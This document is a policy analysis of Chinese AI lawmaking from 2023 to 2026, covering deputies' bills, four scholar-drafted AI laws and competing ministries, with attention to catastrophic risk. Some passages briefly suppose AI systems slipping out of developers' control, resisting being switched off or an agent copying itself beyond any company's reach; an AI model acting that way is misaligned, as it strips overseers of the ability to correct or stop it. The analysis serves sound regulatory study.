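Deputies submitted an average of 465 bills a year from 2013 to 2022. The number fell to 271 in 2023, rose to 298 in 2024 and fell to 269 in 2025. In March 2026 it was 226, the lowest in at least two decades, according to *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao 2026). Nearly all of the 2025 and 2026 bills proposed legislation (268 and 222, respectively).

The legislature seems to have wanted this decline. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has arranged for government bodies to recommend topics to deputies and brief them on government priorities before the session. Delegations also appear to check more of their members' submissions in advance for political, legal and general quality. Changhao infers in *May 2025* (2025) that delegations filter out some bills that are politically unsuitable, duplicate others or don't match what the government bodies want.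 The number of suggestions has not fallen in the same way, probably because one person's suggestion is harder to monitor than a bill that needs 30 signatures. The session's secretariat had received more than 7,000 suggestions by 10 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Lawmakers submit 226 proposals to annual legislative session* (2026).

A deputy who wanted to require testing of frontier models would first have to get the proposal through this vetting. The obvious approach would be to propose the requirement as part of the AI legislation that officials have already promised. A separate bill on catastrophic risk would look like a new project, and no ministry has publicly asked for such a bill.

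Most bills concern laws that officials already plan to write. The share was 53.6 per cent in 2026, counting only the five-year plan, and more than 60 per cent in 2025, though Changhao's wording for 2025 seems to include the annual plans as well. The share is much higher in some fields. Of the 37 deputies' bills covered in the NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee's 2023 report, 32 concerned eight laws that were already in a plan.

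The official tally counts bills that match a listed project, even if the project didn't begin as a bill, so it doesn't show how often a bill gets a new law onto a plan. Changhao's account of the 2025 replies gives a rough idea. It describes 12 proposals for new or amended laws, chosen mainly because they were not yet in a plan. A committee promised to push for a place in the next annual plan for only two of them, on agricultural insurance and farm machinery. Neither was among the main bills for review in 2026 that a spokesperson previewed.

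The Black Soil Protection Law shows that deputies' proposals can become law. In 2021 deputies proposed a law to protect the fertile dark soil of China's north-east. The NPC Agriculture and Rural Affairs Committee wrote a draft and submitted it to the Standing Committee the same year, and the law passed in June 2022. It helped that the subject was narrow and that the committee was able and willing to draft the law itself. An AI law lacks both advantages, because it affects many ministries and the committee that handles the AI bills has so far mostly urged others to draft faster.

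Deputies have waited far longer on other subjects. For years they asked for a law on household registration, the system that ties public services to a person's registered home. In 2002 an NPC committee agreed that the 1950s rules no longer met practical needs, but the law did not become a formal project in a five-year plan until 2023.

### The AI law bills from 2023 to 2026

The sponsors of the 2023 bill argued that China's regulation of AI left pressing problems in safety, ethics and privacy. They wanted a law that would protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, establish a suitable regulatory framework and promote international cooperation and standards. NPC Observer's summary of the bill comes from the report of the NPC's Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee. "Safety" could include loss of human control, but the summary doesn't mention it.

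In its reply, the committee said that State Council agencies had done preliminary research, in particular on privacy and liability for harm. Neither topic would lead naturally to testing models for dangerous capabilities. The committee promised to study the major issues and to urge the agencies to draft faster, so that an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

In 2024 Fang Yan and other deputies proposed an AI law that would strengthen protection of state secrets and counter AI-enabled espionage. Their proposal dealt with *anquan* in the narrow sense of security.

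The 2024 reply was much more informative. The committee disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work on an AI law and had written a "framework draft", but not what the draft contained. It also said it was doing its own research. The State Council's plans had never named a drafting ministry, so in this case a deputy bill brought out a new fact.

Replies from 2024 on other proposed laws show how far the AI law had progressed by comparison. The Financial and Economic Affairs Committee had formed a team with 18 other agencies to draft a law promoting the digital economy, and the team began work that May. The NDRC answered that the necessity and feasibility of a chips law needed more debate, and the committee agreed. The AI law was well ahead of the chips law, but the committee did not report a drafting team as large as the digital economy law's.

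In 2025, Quan Heng and others repeated the request for an AI law. Changhao found no meaningful update in that year's reply, so the committee apparently had nothing more to announce about the framework draft it had disclosed a year earlier.

News reports can make such a request look like an official decision. Werner (2025), in *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, attributed to the legislature a proposal that came only from some of its members. In a November update, Werner wrote that China had "instead" moved to regulate AI through its cybersecurity framework, which overstates the change because AI legislation remained in the plans for 2026.

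In 2026 Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy and president of the Sichuan Lawyers Association, used the less formal route, a suggestion, to call for "steadily" advancing AI legislation in order to balance development with *anquan* and support China's technological self-reliance. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an October article in Procuratorate Daily, quoted Li as saying that a comprehensive law is necessary in the long run. Li also wanted stricter liability for AI developers and controllers to curb current abuses.

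Liability of this kind suits the harms in the article, such as a model that produced degrading images of soldiers. It works less well against catastrophic risk, because a court can act only after an attack or a loss of control, and no developer could pay for the damage. The article opened with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the scaling of its models because of rising risks. But the experts in the article mostly discussed training data, labels on AI-generated content and responsibility for harmful output, and none proposed testing frontier models for the risks that led to OpenAI's decision.

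The committees' replies to the 2026 bills are still incomplete. On 6 November the Standing Committee adopted reports from five committees, covering supervisory and judicial affairs, the economy, the environment, agriculture and social development. Xinhua's list does not include the education and science committee, which answered the AI law bills in 2023 and 2024. By convention the remaining reports come in December, and news of the framework draft would naturally appear in that committee's report. The report could also show whether the science ministry is still in charge, which is less clear now that NDRC officials are making public promises about the law.

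### What deputies ask for on AI

Requests for a general AI law are a small part of what deputies and CPPCC members say about AI. Before the March 2026 meetings, MLex's *China's AI push takes spotlight as Two Sessions nears* (2026) reported that lawmakers were preparing proposals on data shortages, smart manufacturing and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). The year before, China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025) covered calls for better copyright protection and for laws against AI-generated fakes.

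The table sorts 14 examples from 2023 to 2026, including bills on the data and chips that AI depends on.

| Subject | Who spoke up | What they wanted or warned about |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Sponsors of the 2023 bill; Fang Yan and others (2024); Li Shiliang (2026) | Ethics and a regulatory framework; protection of state secrets; steady progress on legislation |
| Industry support | Si Fuchun and others (2024) | A chips law covering supply chains, materials and equipment |
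| Data and copyright | Tang Weijian and others, the Yunnan delegation, and Wu of the China Writers Association (all 2025) | A law on data as a resource; grading of cross-border data; copyright rules for AI |
| Deepfakes | Zhong of the appliance maker Midea (2025) | Better laws against AI-generated fakes |
| Minors | The Yunnan delegation, in the same data bill | Special protection for data involving children's privacy |
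| Jobs | Ma Yide and Yao Jinbo (2026) | Assessment of AI's effects on employment; training in AI skills |
| Extreme risk and cyberattacks | Zhou Hongyi, Qi Xiangdong, Zong Qiang and Miao Wei (2026) | AI-driven hacking; loss of human control; emergency drills |

Three of the 14, by Zhou, Qi and Zong, raised AI-enabled cyberattacks, which would be a catastrophic risk if large enough. Only Qi also raised loss of human control. None of the public summaries of the 14 mentioned biological or chemical weapons. Thousands of other suggestions and proposals get no press coverage, and the texts of the bills are not public, so a few more could mention catastrophic risk. But if it were a common theme, it would probably appear more often in the proposals that journalists and newsletters covered.

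Qi, the chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou, the founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Zong, who works for China Telecom, was more concerned with malicious code and with fraud that uses faked voices in real time. All three wanted to use AI for cyber defence. This is a reasonable response to hacking, and security companies can sell it, but it would not require frontier developers to test their models or delay releasing them.

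Only Zong proposed dedicated legislation, and only Zong is an NPC deputy. Qi and Zhou sit in the CPPCC, whose members cannot sign deputy bills, and the clearest warning about loss of control came from one of them. Miao Wei, a former industry minister and also a CPPCC member, came closer to proposing a government procedure for large incidents. In a People's Daily article, Miao proposed that several departments jointly manage AI emergencies and hold regular drills. This would put duties on officials but leave developers' obligations unchanged.

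The most detailed duty on companies in this group concerns jobs. Ma Yide, a law school dean, proposed that companies assess the effects on employment before they replace workers with AI on a large scale, in a system modelled on environmental impact assessments. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) describes further steps, including monitoring during deployment and company funds for retraining where a project destroys more jobs than it creates. With small changes, the same design could work for dangerous capabilities, by requiring a test before release, monitoring afterwards and consequences for a bad result. Deputies can evidently propose a duty in that much detail, but none of the 14 did so for frontier risk.

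### Do bills set the agenda or support it?

NPC Observer cites a study by the legal scholar Xing Binwen, who reviewed committee reports on 10,072 deputy bills from 1983 to 2015. Xing found that bills can influence legislative plans, keep up pressure on slow projects, affect the content of official drafts and push ministries to enforce existing law. The 1993 consumer protection law, for example, was added to the legislative plans because of bills submitted in earlier years. Chinese law now requires the Standing Committee to consider bills and suggestions when it makes its plans, so it finishes each annual plan after the March session.

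For AI, the dates are consistent with that kind of influence but don't prove it. Deputies submitted their AI bill in March 2023, and the State Council listed a draft AI law three months later. Its agencies had done preliminary research by the end of the year, though it isn't clear whether they started before the bill arrived. Deputies asked again in 2025, but the State Council still took the draft law off its list.

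For comparison, deputies in 2025 proposed a law to promote the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. The regulators agreed in principle but called the field immature and preferred to deal with urgent needs first, partly through lower-ranking regulations. The airspace regulations that the justice minister promised for 2026 fit that preference. The officials followed their own order of priorities, even though they broadly shared the deputies' aim.

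Most of the evidence suggests that deputies tend to support what officials already intend. More than half of their bills concern planned laws, and ministries recommend topics to them in advance. *Motions prioritize emerging industries* (Cao, 2026) reported that more than two-thirds of the 2026 bills focused on goals related to the new Five-Year Plan, such as a modern industrial system. However, 103 of that year's 222 legislative bills concerned laws outside the five-year legislative plan, so the vetting still leaves deputies some room for their own ideas.

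Deputies' bills can also help a law that is already being drafted. In 2023 deputies submitted 17 bills for a law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, which an NPC committee was already drafting. The Standing Committee passed the law in November 2026. Xing argues that repeated bills help build consensus behind difficult laws and oblige the drafters to report on their progress every year. The AI law bills clearly obliged drafters to report on their progress, at least in 2024.

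Deputies have more say over details once a government bill is under review, because the Constitution and Law Committee then handles related deputy bills and promises to use their proposals. But a deputy bill has rarely become the basis of a law. NPC Observer identifies one case, a 2007 amendment to the Civil Procedure Law, whose lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court and had supplied a well-drafted text. Thirty deputies who wanted to require testing of frontier models would do best to submit the exact clause while an AI bill was between readings. The March 2027 session is the last at which the current deputies can submit bills. Unless the Standing Committee gives an AI law its first reading before then, they will still be commenting on a draft they have not seen.

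## What the scholar-drafted AI laws say about extreme risk

The texts of deputies' AI bills are not public, but four groups of Chinese legal scholars have published complete draft laws since August 2023. These drafts have no official standing, but no ministry has published its own, so they are the best public evidence of how Chinese lawyers would turn worries about frontier AI into legal provisions.

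The two long drafts from 2023 and 2024 put substantial duties on developers of large models, with maximum fines of 50 million yuan or more. Neither mentions biological or chemical weapons. These and later proposals come closer to addressing loss of human control than any other specific catastrophe.

### Permits for a list of risky AI

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released version 1.0 of its Model Law in August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed a draft AI law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, led the team. The text came out of an academy research project on AI ethics review and regulation, so the sponsor on record is the academy rather than a ministry. The drafters offered it as a reference for legislators, according to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial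 Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available in full translation from DigiChina, relies mainly on a "negative list" of AI products and services. Under Articles 23 and 24, a company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list. Providers of all other AI would only have to file some information within ten working days of launch. A new National AI Office would write and update the list and issue the permits.

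To get a permit, an applicant must be a company or other legal entity based in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs staff trained in human supervision, an emergency plan and "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, and it must submit a safety assessment. Once the application is complete, the office has 45 days to decide and can extend this by ten days. If a technical improvement changes the risks, the developer must apply again.

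For frontier AI, this would be the earliest checkpoint in any of the drafts, because a developer would need the permit before training a listed model. But the drafters did not say whether frontier models would be on the list. They told the office to consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, stole or misused it. These criteria fit a model that could help terrorists much better than one that slips out of its developer's control without any outside attack. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that arranged the translation, thought the balance between safety and innovation would depend on what regulators put on the list.

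Developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) have extra duties under Article 43, whether or not their models are on the list. They must manage risks to national security and the public interest, cut off customers who seriously break the law, and set up an independent oversight body with mostly outside members. Much of this closely follows Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to large internet platforms. The borrowed clauses suit a company that has to police its business customers, but they don't require a developer to find out whether its own model has dangerous abilities.

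Article 4 sets out the principle that people must always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 applies this to providers of listed AI, who must ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs autonomously. Under Article 34, if a security incident or defect reveals a problem that arose during development, the developer must suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem. Article 54 lets the National AI Office order a company to suspend development or services that the office thinks may cause harm.

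The penalties have gaps that look like drafting slips. Article 61 covers only breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so the duty in Article 33 to test AI for safety before release carries no administrative fine. Article 63 sets fines for operating without a permit, but it cites Article 32, which only lets people ask the office for explanations, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban. An official drafter could easily correct both.

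### "Critical AI" without a general permit

Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) led the second group, which published its draft in March 2024. Six of the seven authors work at universities. The other, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles and names no commissioning body.

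The draft creates no general permit system for AI. Under Article 49, developers need a licence only where a law or an administrative regulation requires one. The draft relies instead on risk assessments, which Article 42 requires developers and providers to carry out before they offer a product and to repeat after any significant change. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. It must cover bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, "security risks", ethics review, and whether the safeguards match the level of risk. A regulator could ask for tests of whether a product could help with weapons under "security risks", but a company could also cover every required topic without running such tests.

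Stricter rules apply to "critical AI", which under Article 50 includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use. Regulators would set the thresholds. If a model had to meet all three thresholds, a very capable model that its developer used only internally could fall outside the category.

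Once regulators identified a system as critical AI, its provider would have seven working days to register. Developers and providers would have to appoint a person responsible for safety, assess risks at least once a year and report the results. They would also need an emergency plan and have to activate it as soon as an incident occurred. Under Article 62, regulators would inspect and test critical AI at random and hold regular emergency drills.

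The draft is weakest on shutdown. Article 56 says that developers and providers "may" interrupt a system's operation when necessary, but it does not require them to, and they must resume operation promptly once the risk has passed. Article 16 contains the draft's clearest emergency takeover power, but that power is meant to keep data centres running. It lets regulators appoint another operator if a data centre runs into serious trouble.

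Article 77, the most relevant to frontier AI, requires developers of general-purpose AI to ensure safety through "value alignment" (making a system's behaviour match human values) and other technical means. They must also assess safety regularly, in line with the system's risks and capabilities, and report the results. The English translation uses the heading "AGI", but today's leading models already fit Article 94's definition of the term, which is AI with broad cognitive capabilities that is useful in several fields. Article 82 punishes any breach of the law, so the duties in Article 77 carry a fine, unlike the Model Law's testing duty.

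### Nanjing's short basic law

Chen Kun and other scholars at Nanjing University Law School released "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier drafts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Chen had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law, and separate ones on risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. The Nanjing text is the basic law, and its Article 2 leaves the details to later rules.

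Article 25 bans certain uses of AI, including terrorism, harm to national security and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 lists high-risk activities. Some are listed because of where people use AI, such as hospitals or courts, and others because the system can spread content on a large scale, make automated decisions or mobilise society in ways that may cause "systemic risk". The drafts rarely classify AI by capability, and the capabilities listed here suggest more concern about public opinion and social order than about weapons or loss of control. Articles 29 to 36 set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users.

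A short law would appeal to legislators who worry that AI will outgrow a detailed one. But departmental rules would probably supply the details, and on their own they can set only small fines and can't create a licensing requirement. For frontier developers, Chen's approach would therefore depend heavily on the separate risk law or on a State Council regulation.

### Zhejiang's test of whether a system fits its task

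Four institutes linked to Zhejiang University launched the newest draft on 24 September 2026. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the team spent almost six months on it and cut it from 174 articles to 99 over five rounds of revision. Team members visited more than 20 companies and discussed the draft with ministries. While working on it, they also did research for two local ordinances in Hangzhou, the provincial capital, where many AI companies are based.

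Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, supplied the theory. Sun argues that AI risk comes from a mismatch between three things, and not from how powerful a machine is:

| Element | What assessors would look at | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act | Autonomy, access to tools, continuous operation, power to change digital or physical surroundings | Four, from assisting people to acting autonomously |
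| Cognitive maturity | Accuracy, error correction, security, limits on behaviour, conditions for human takeover | Four, from basic to "highly controlled" |
| Task | Severity and likelihood of harm, number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible | Three, from low to high impact |

Assessors would judge a specific version of a system for a specific use and setting, and reassess it when any of these changed. Under the draft, a task is presumed to have a high impact if it involves life and health, public safety or significant effects on large numbers of people. The draft bans some uses at every level.

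The theory handles loss of control fairly well. A system that can act for days without supervision, but that people can't reliably stop, is a clear mismatch, and the assessment would detect it if the tests were good enough. Deliberate misuse is harder to address. A model that answers questions about viruses accurately and reliably would score well on maturity, and its developer might describe its task as general question answering. The danger comes from a user who chooses a different task after release, and greater accuracy makes the model more useful to that user. Regulators could respond by assessing the worst task that a released model makes possible. The theory allows this, since Sun wants grades to reflect the greatest harm a system could cause, but "fit" between a system and its assigned task is an indirect way to assess that harm.

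Sun acknowledges that more work is needed on how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Until both are settled, companies and regulators could apply the same article very differently.

The team published version 2.0 six weeks later, on 7 November. Its additions concern AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) describes rules that would keep an agent within the permissions its user has given. If an action such as moving money, deleting important data or controlling equipment could have serious or hard-to-reverse results, a person would have to confirm it or set limits in advance. Users could pause a task or withdraw permission, and the companies involved would then have to stop any further steps within their control.

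These rules are small-scale versions of human control, and an agent built to obey them would be safer in more dangerous settings too. But they protect a user from an unreliable agent; 杨's examples are wrong food orders and duplicate payments. They would do little if the user were the attacker, or if the agent had copied itself to a computer that none of the companies controlled.

### Which clauses reach catastrophic risk

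The table grades each clause on the four-level scale: 1 for a principle, 2 for a power to make rules, 3 for a duty and 4 for a duty with penalties. The last column gives the catastrophic hazard, if any, that the clause addresses. A clause with a high grade but no listed hazard could cover catastrophic risk only if a later rule or standard applied it to that risk.

| Draft | Provision | Articles | Strength | Catastrophic hazard |
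|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASS 1.0 (2023) | People can always supervise and control AI | 4 | 1 | Loss of control |
| | Permits for listed AI | 23–29, 63 | 4, if the wrong cross-reference is fixed | None; depends on the list |
| | Safety testing before release | 33 | 3 | None |
| | Withdrawal while a development problem remains | 34, 61 | 4 | None |
| | Risk management before and during use | 38, 61 | 4 | None |
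| | Foundation-model duties | 43, 61 | 4 | None |
| | Human takeover of listed AI | 50, 61 | 4 | Loss of control |
| Zhang group (2024) | Risk assessment before release | 42, 82 | 4 | None |
| | Yearly assessment of critical AI | 54, 82 | 4 | None |
| | Emergency plan for critical AI | 56, 82 | 4 | None |
| | Interrupting operation in an emergency | 56 | No duty | None |
| | Alignment and assessment of general-purpose AI | 77, 82 | 4 | Loss of control, by implication |
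| Nanjing 1.0 (2026) | Ban on terrorist and other harmful uses | 25 | 3 | Misuse, in general terms |
| | High-risk class, with details in later rules | 2, 26 | 2 | None |
| Zhejiang 1.0 (2026) | Assessment of fit between system and task | – | 3 | Loss of control, by implication |
| Zhejiang 2.0 (2026) | Confirmation and pause rules for agents | – | 3 | None |

The CASS duty to let people take over is the only provision in the table that both directly addresses a catastrophic hazard and carries a penalty. It applies only to listed AI. In Article 81, Zhang and colleagues mention terrorists' illegal use of AI as a subject for international police cooperation, but the article places no duty on developers.

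In serious cases, the CASS draft allows a fine of 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and the draft from Zhang's group allows 50 million yuan or 5 per cent. Even the fixed sum is far more than a ministry can impose under its own rules. Both scales closely follow the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent. Legislators have already accepted fines of that size, so an enacted AI law could easily include them. But both drafts also offer leniency to companies with good compliance systems, and under the CASS draft such a company could escape administrative punishment altogether.

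The two groups disagree about who should regulate AI. The CASS team would give a single National AI Office the power to issue permits, write rules, monitor risks and investigate breaches. Zhang's group would keep existing departments in charge of their own fields, under a national coordination mechanism. A single office could build the staff and skills to test frontier models, whereas if several departments share the work, a general-purpose model might fall under all of them or none. Ministries have a strong interest in this choice, so the provisions on the regulator are among the less likely parts of either draft to survive unchanged.

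### Open models and research

Article 95 of the Zhang group's draft excludes "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so this exception could cover some of the country's most capable models. Developers that release models this way might not have to assess risks, do alignment work or report incidents, even though nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The exception's scope would depend heavily on whether a model counts as open source if its developer publishes the weights but not the training data.

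The same article excludes scientific research, and an assessment is due only before a product reaches users. This leaves a second gap, because a model can cause harm before release if it escapes control during training or if someone steals it from the laboratory. The CASS draft has better coverage because it has no exemption for open source or research, and its permits apply to development as well as release.

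Two other scholars, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, have since proposed a middle course in a 2026 paper summarised by Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. They see no urgent need to regulate open models now but warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They want a permanent centre to assess open models and sort them into three tiers by capability and by how widely they could spread. The top tier would be highly capable models that could pose serious threats if used maliciously. This criterion is close to a catastrophic-risk test and would cover models that Article 95 exempts.

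Hangzhou's development and reform commission has a related idea in its draft ordinance to promote the AI industry, on which it asked for comments by 27 August 2026. According to 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026), the draft includes graded safety assessments for open-source AI and a mechanism to exempt open-source data from some liability. The ordinance is meant to attract business, and the report does not link the assessments to weapons or loss of control. Still, the draft shows that a government drafter can both support open source and want it assessed.

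### Extreme risk in the proposals of 2026

In spring 2026 both of the older groups began to write openly about extreme risk. The CASS team had already revised its Model Law several times. Version 1.1, issued in September 2023, dealt with safety issues and the division of responsibilities, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0, issued on 16 April 2024, again combined a negative list with record-keeping, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). In spring 2026 the team published ten "core changes" for a version 4.0.

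As described, the fourth change would give developers a duty to monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. The sixth change extends this to agents. The proposal clearly improves on Article 43 of the first version, which covered only risks such as those to national security and the public interest, because it names a hazard and gives developers something to do about it. The team had published only an outline when AI Safety in China reported on it in April, so the penalty, the threshold for a foundation model and the future of the permit system were not yet clear.

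In an article setting out ten research topics in AI law, the CUPL group argued that risks are shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as AI becomes more capable. It named misuse and loss of control among the extreme risks, and proposed remedies including safety standards for frontier technology, early warning, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Chinese state media shared the article widely. But the article is a research agenda and does not amend the group's 2024 draft, its only full text, which still contains the open-source exemption and the optional shutdown.

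The newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that a national AI law, if one comes, is now more likely to cover extreme risks. That seems right, since an official drafter who wants such a clause can now point to two well-known groups. But the newsletter's publisher promotes AI safety and looks for such passages, and its evidence is only about what scholars want.

The Zhejiang drafts suggest a different trend. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that the team responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Hangzhou Net's *打破AI“围墙花园”* (2026) reports that speakers from universities and industry at the November launch of version 2.0 agreed that AI legislation should serve the industry's development and that AI should be safe and controllable. A pre-release test for a handful of frontier models could meet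 both demands, but a company lobbying for fewer pre-launch procedures would probably object to it.

### The case against legislating around risks

Sun's theory also underlies the most developed argument against focusing a law on extreme risk. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, describes public anxiety about dangers ranging from biased algorithms to machines that come to dominate people. People who feel it tend to call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. The essay argues that this lumps together risks that belong to different technologies, uses and stages of development, so a law built around a list of risks could no longer match what AI systems can actually do. It also argues that many of the listed risks share a cause, the mismatch between a system's power to act and its understanding, and that legislators would do better to regulate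 that mismatch.

This is a good argument against a long list of unrelated harms, which would go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. It is weaker against a short clause on frontier models. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen or resist being switched off examines exactly what a system can do, which is what regulators should study according to the essay. The real disagreement is over whether every ability is acceptable with the right task and supervision. If so, the law only needs to match abilities with suitable tasks and supervision. But if some abilities are too dangerous to release at all, the law needs a limit that applies whatever the task or supervision. Zhejiang's list of banned uses only partly addresses this, because banning a use does not stop a developer from releasing a model that makes the use easy.

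Other critics worry that *anquan* is too broad. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, want a clear safety floor but warn that treating everything as a security matter would hurt innovation. Supporters of a catastrophic-risk clause could accept both points, because regulators would find a narrow clause on named hazards harder to stretch than a general *anquan* duty. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, thinks legislators have spent too long trying to balance safety, efficiency and innovation. Wang would make trust the law's purpose, with rules for trustworthy algorithms, data, companies and governance. Trust is a sensible aim for products that people choose to use, but an AI-assisted attack can harm people who have never used the model.

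Other objections concern timing. According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media in April 2026 called a unified AI law premature or inadvisable because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University argues for moving fast in small steps, since the effects of a new technology may take a decade to become visible. Even Zhang Linghan, who led a 96-article draft, writes approvingly of the present system in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), crediting China with responding rapidly to concrete problems as they arise instead of relying on a single overarching law.

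That method is poorly suited to extreme risks, and in its own research agenda the CUPL group calls for warning systems and emergency procedures to be in place before anything goes wrong.

Scholars at CASS also disagree with one another, so no single view represents the academy's position on the AI law. Zhou Hui's Model Law would require permits, Wang Yi wants a law built on trust, and Zhi Zhenfeng argued in Legal Daily for narrow rules first. Officials who ask the academy for advice could hear any of these views.

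### How a draft can reach officials

The best-documented route is a direct request. In the early 2000s a government office asked a CASS team under Zhou Hanhua to work on a personal information law, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The official project then stalled for years. Technology and law changed so much in the meantime that little of the 2005 text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021, according to DigiChina's forum. The forum's editor adds that scholars' drafts do sometimes feed directly into an official text. None of the four AI groups is known to have had an official request like the one the 2005 team received.

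Scholars' proposals can also reach officials through the people who draft them. MLex reported that Model Law 2.0 had drafters from 20 academies and universities and one company, including government advisers on AI legislation. Cheng Ying's employer, CAICT, advises the industry ministry. These people can explain a clause to officials in person, which probably influences them more than publishing it. The advisers could also shape a scholar draft around what they already expect ministries to accept.

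The scholars also work closely with one another. Zhou Hui joined Zhang Linghan, Cheng Ying and others in a 2024 journal symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, whose editors noted that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute. By 2026 CUPL was inviting many of the CASS authors as guest experts. When both groups raised extreme risk within about a month of each other, officials may therefore have heard from one overlapping network rather than two independent sources.

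Public records show that Zhejiang's team has had contact with ministries and with local lawmaking. National rules sometimes begin locally. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces how rules on autonomous driving and financial AI moved from local experiments to national standards. If Hangzhou adopts its graded assessment of open-source AI and the idea later appears in a national bill, it could plausibly have got there through Hangzhou's ordinance. The public record does not yet show which parts of the ordinance, if any, came from the university.

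All of this is evidence of access, but not of influence. No public source for any of the four groups identifies a clause in an official AI text that can be traced to a scholar draft. The science ministry's "framework draft" would be the natural place to look for one, but the ministry has not published it.

Similar wording in an official bill would be weak evidence that it drew on the scholars' drafts, because scholars borrow heavily from state sources and the bill's drafters could have taken the wording directly from those. The CASS outline for version 4.0 calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same three steps that Xi Jinping listed in April 2025 and the Five-Year Plan repeated. The term "critical AI" echoes the "critical information infrastructure" of the Cybersecurity Law, and China already uses negative lists to control market access and foreign investment.

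The duty in Article 77 to make general-purpose AI safe through value alignment would be better evidence of the draft's influence, because it has no obvious model in the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. If it appeared in a government bill alongside the same reporting duty, the Zhang group's draft would be a likely source.

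## Which ministries compete over the law

The scholars' drafts differ on whether a new office or the existing ministries should regulate AI. The ministries will have a large influence on that decision, because some will help write the government's draft and the drafters must consult the others. Six have an obvious stake: the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security. None has publicly detailed what the law should require of frontier developers, so outsiders have to infer each one's interests from its powers and past conduct.

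### What each ministry already controls

The CAC has the most control over AI products. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public generally have to assess the security of these services and file them with the CAC. They filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to a 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

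The filing is not formally a licence, but companies that skip it risk official action. In a campaign that began in April 2026, cyberspace officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, as the law firm Merits & Tree reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026). Their targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. As its contribution to the campaign, the developer MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, which has some bearing on catastrophic risk. The campaign's next phase covers false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid commenters.

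The CAC therefore has experience stopping a product, but mostly over content. Its compliance audits focus on whether models respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A model could pass such an audit and still be able to help someone plan a biological attack.

MIIT regulates telecommunications and promotes the technology industry. On AI, it works mainly through standards and ethics review. Its plan for an AI standards committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, covers identifying and preventing AI risks, as well as datasets, hardware and models. The plan places the secretariat at CAICT, an institute that employs someone who helped write the Zhang group's draft law, and includes AI companies among the intended members. MIIT could therefore help write the tests for frontier models, with developers involved from the start, and have its own institute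 run them.

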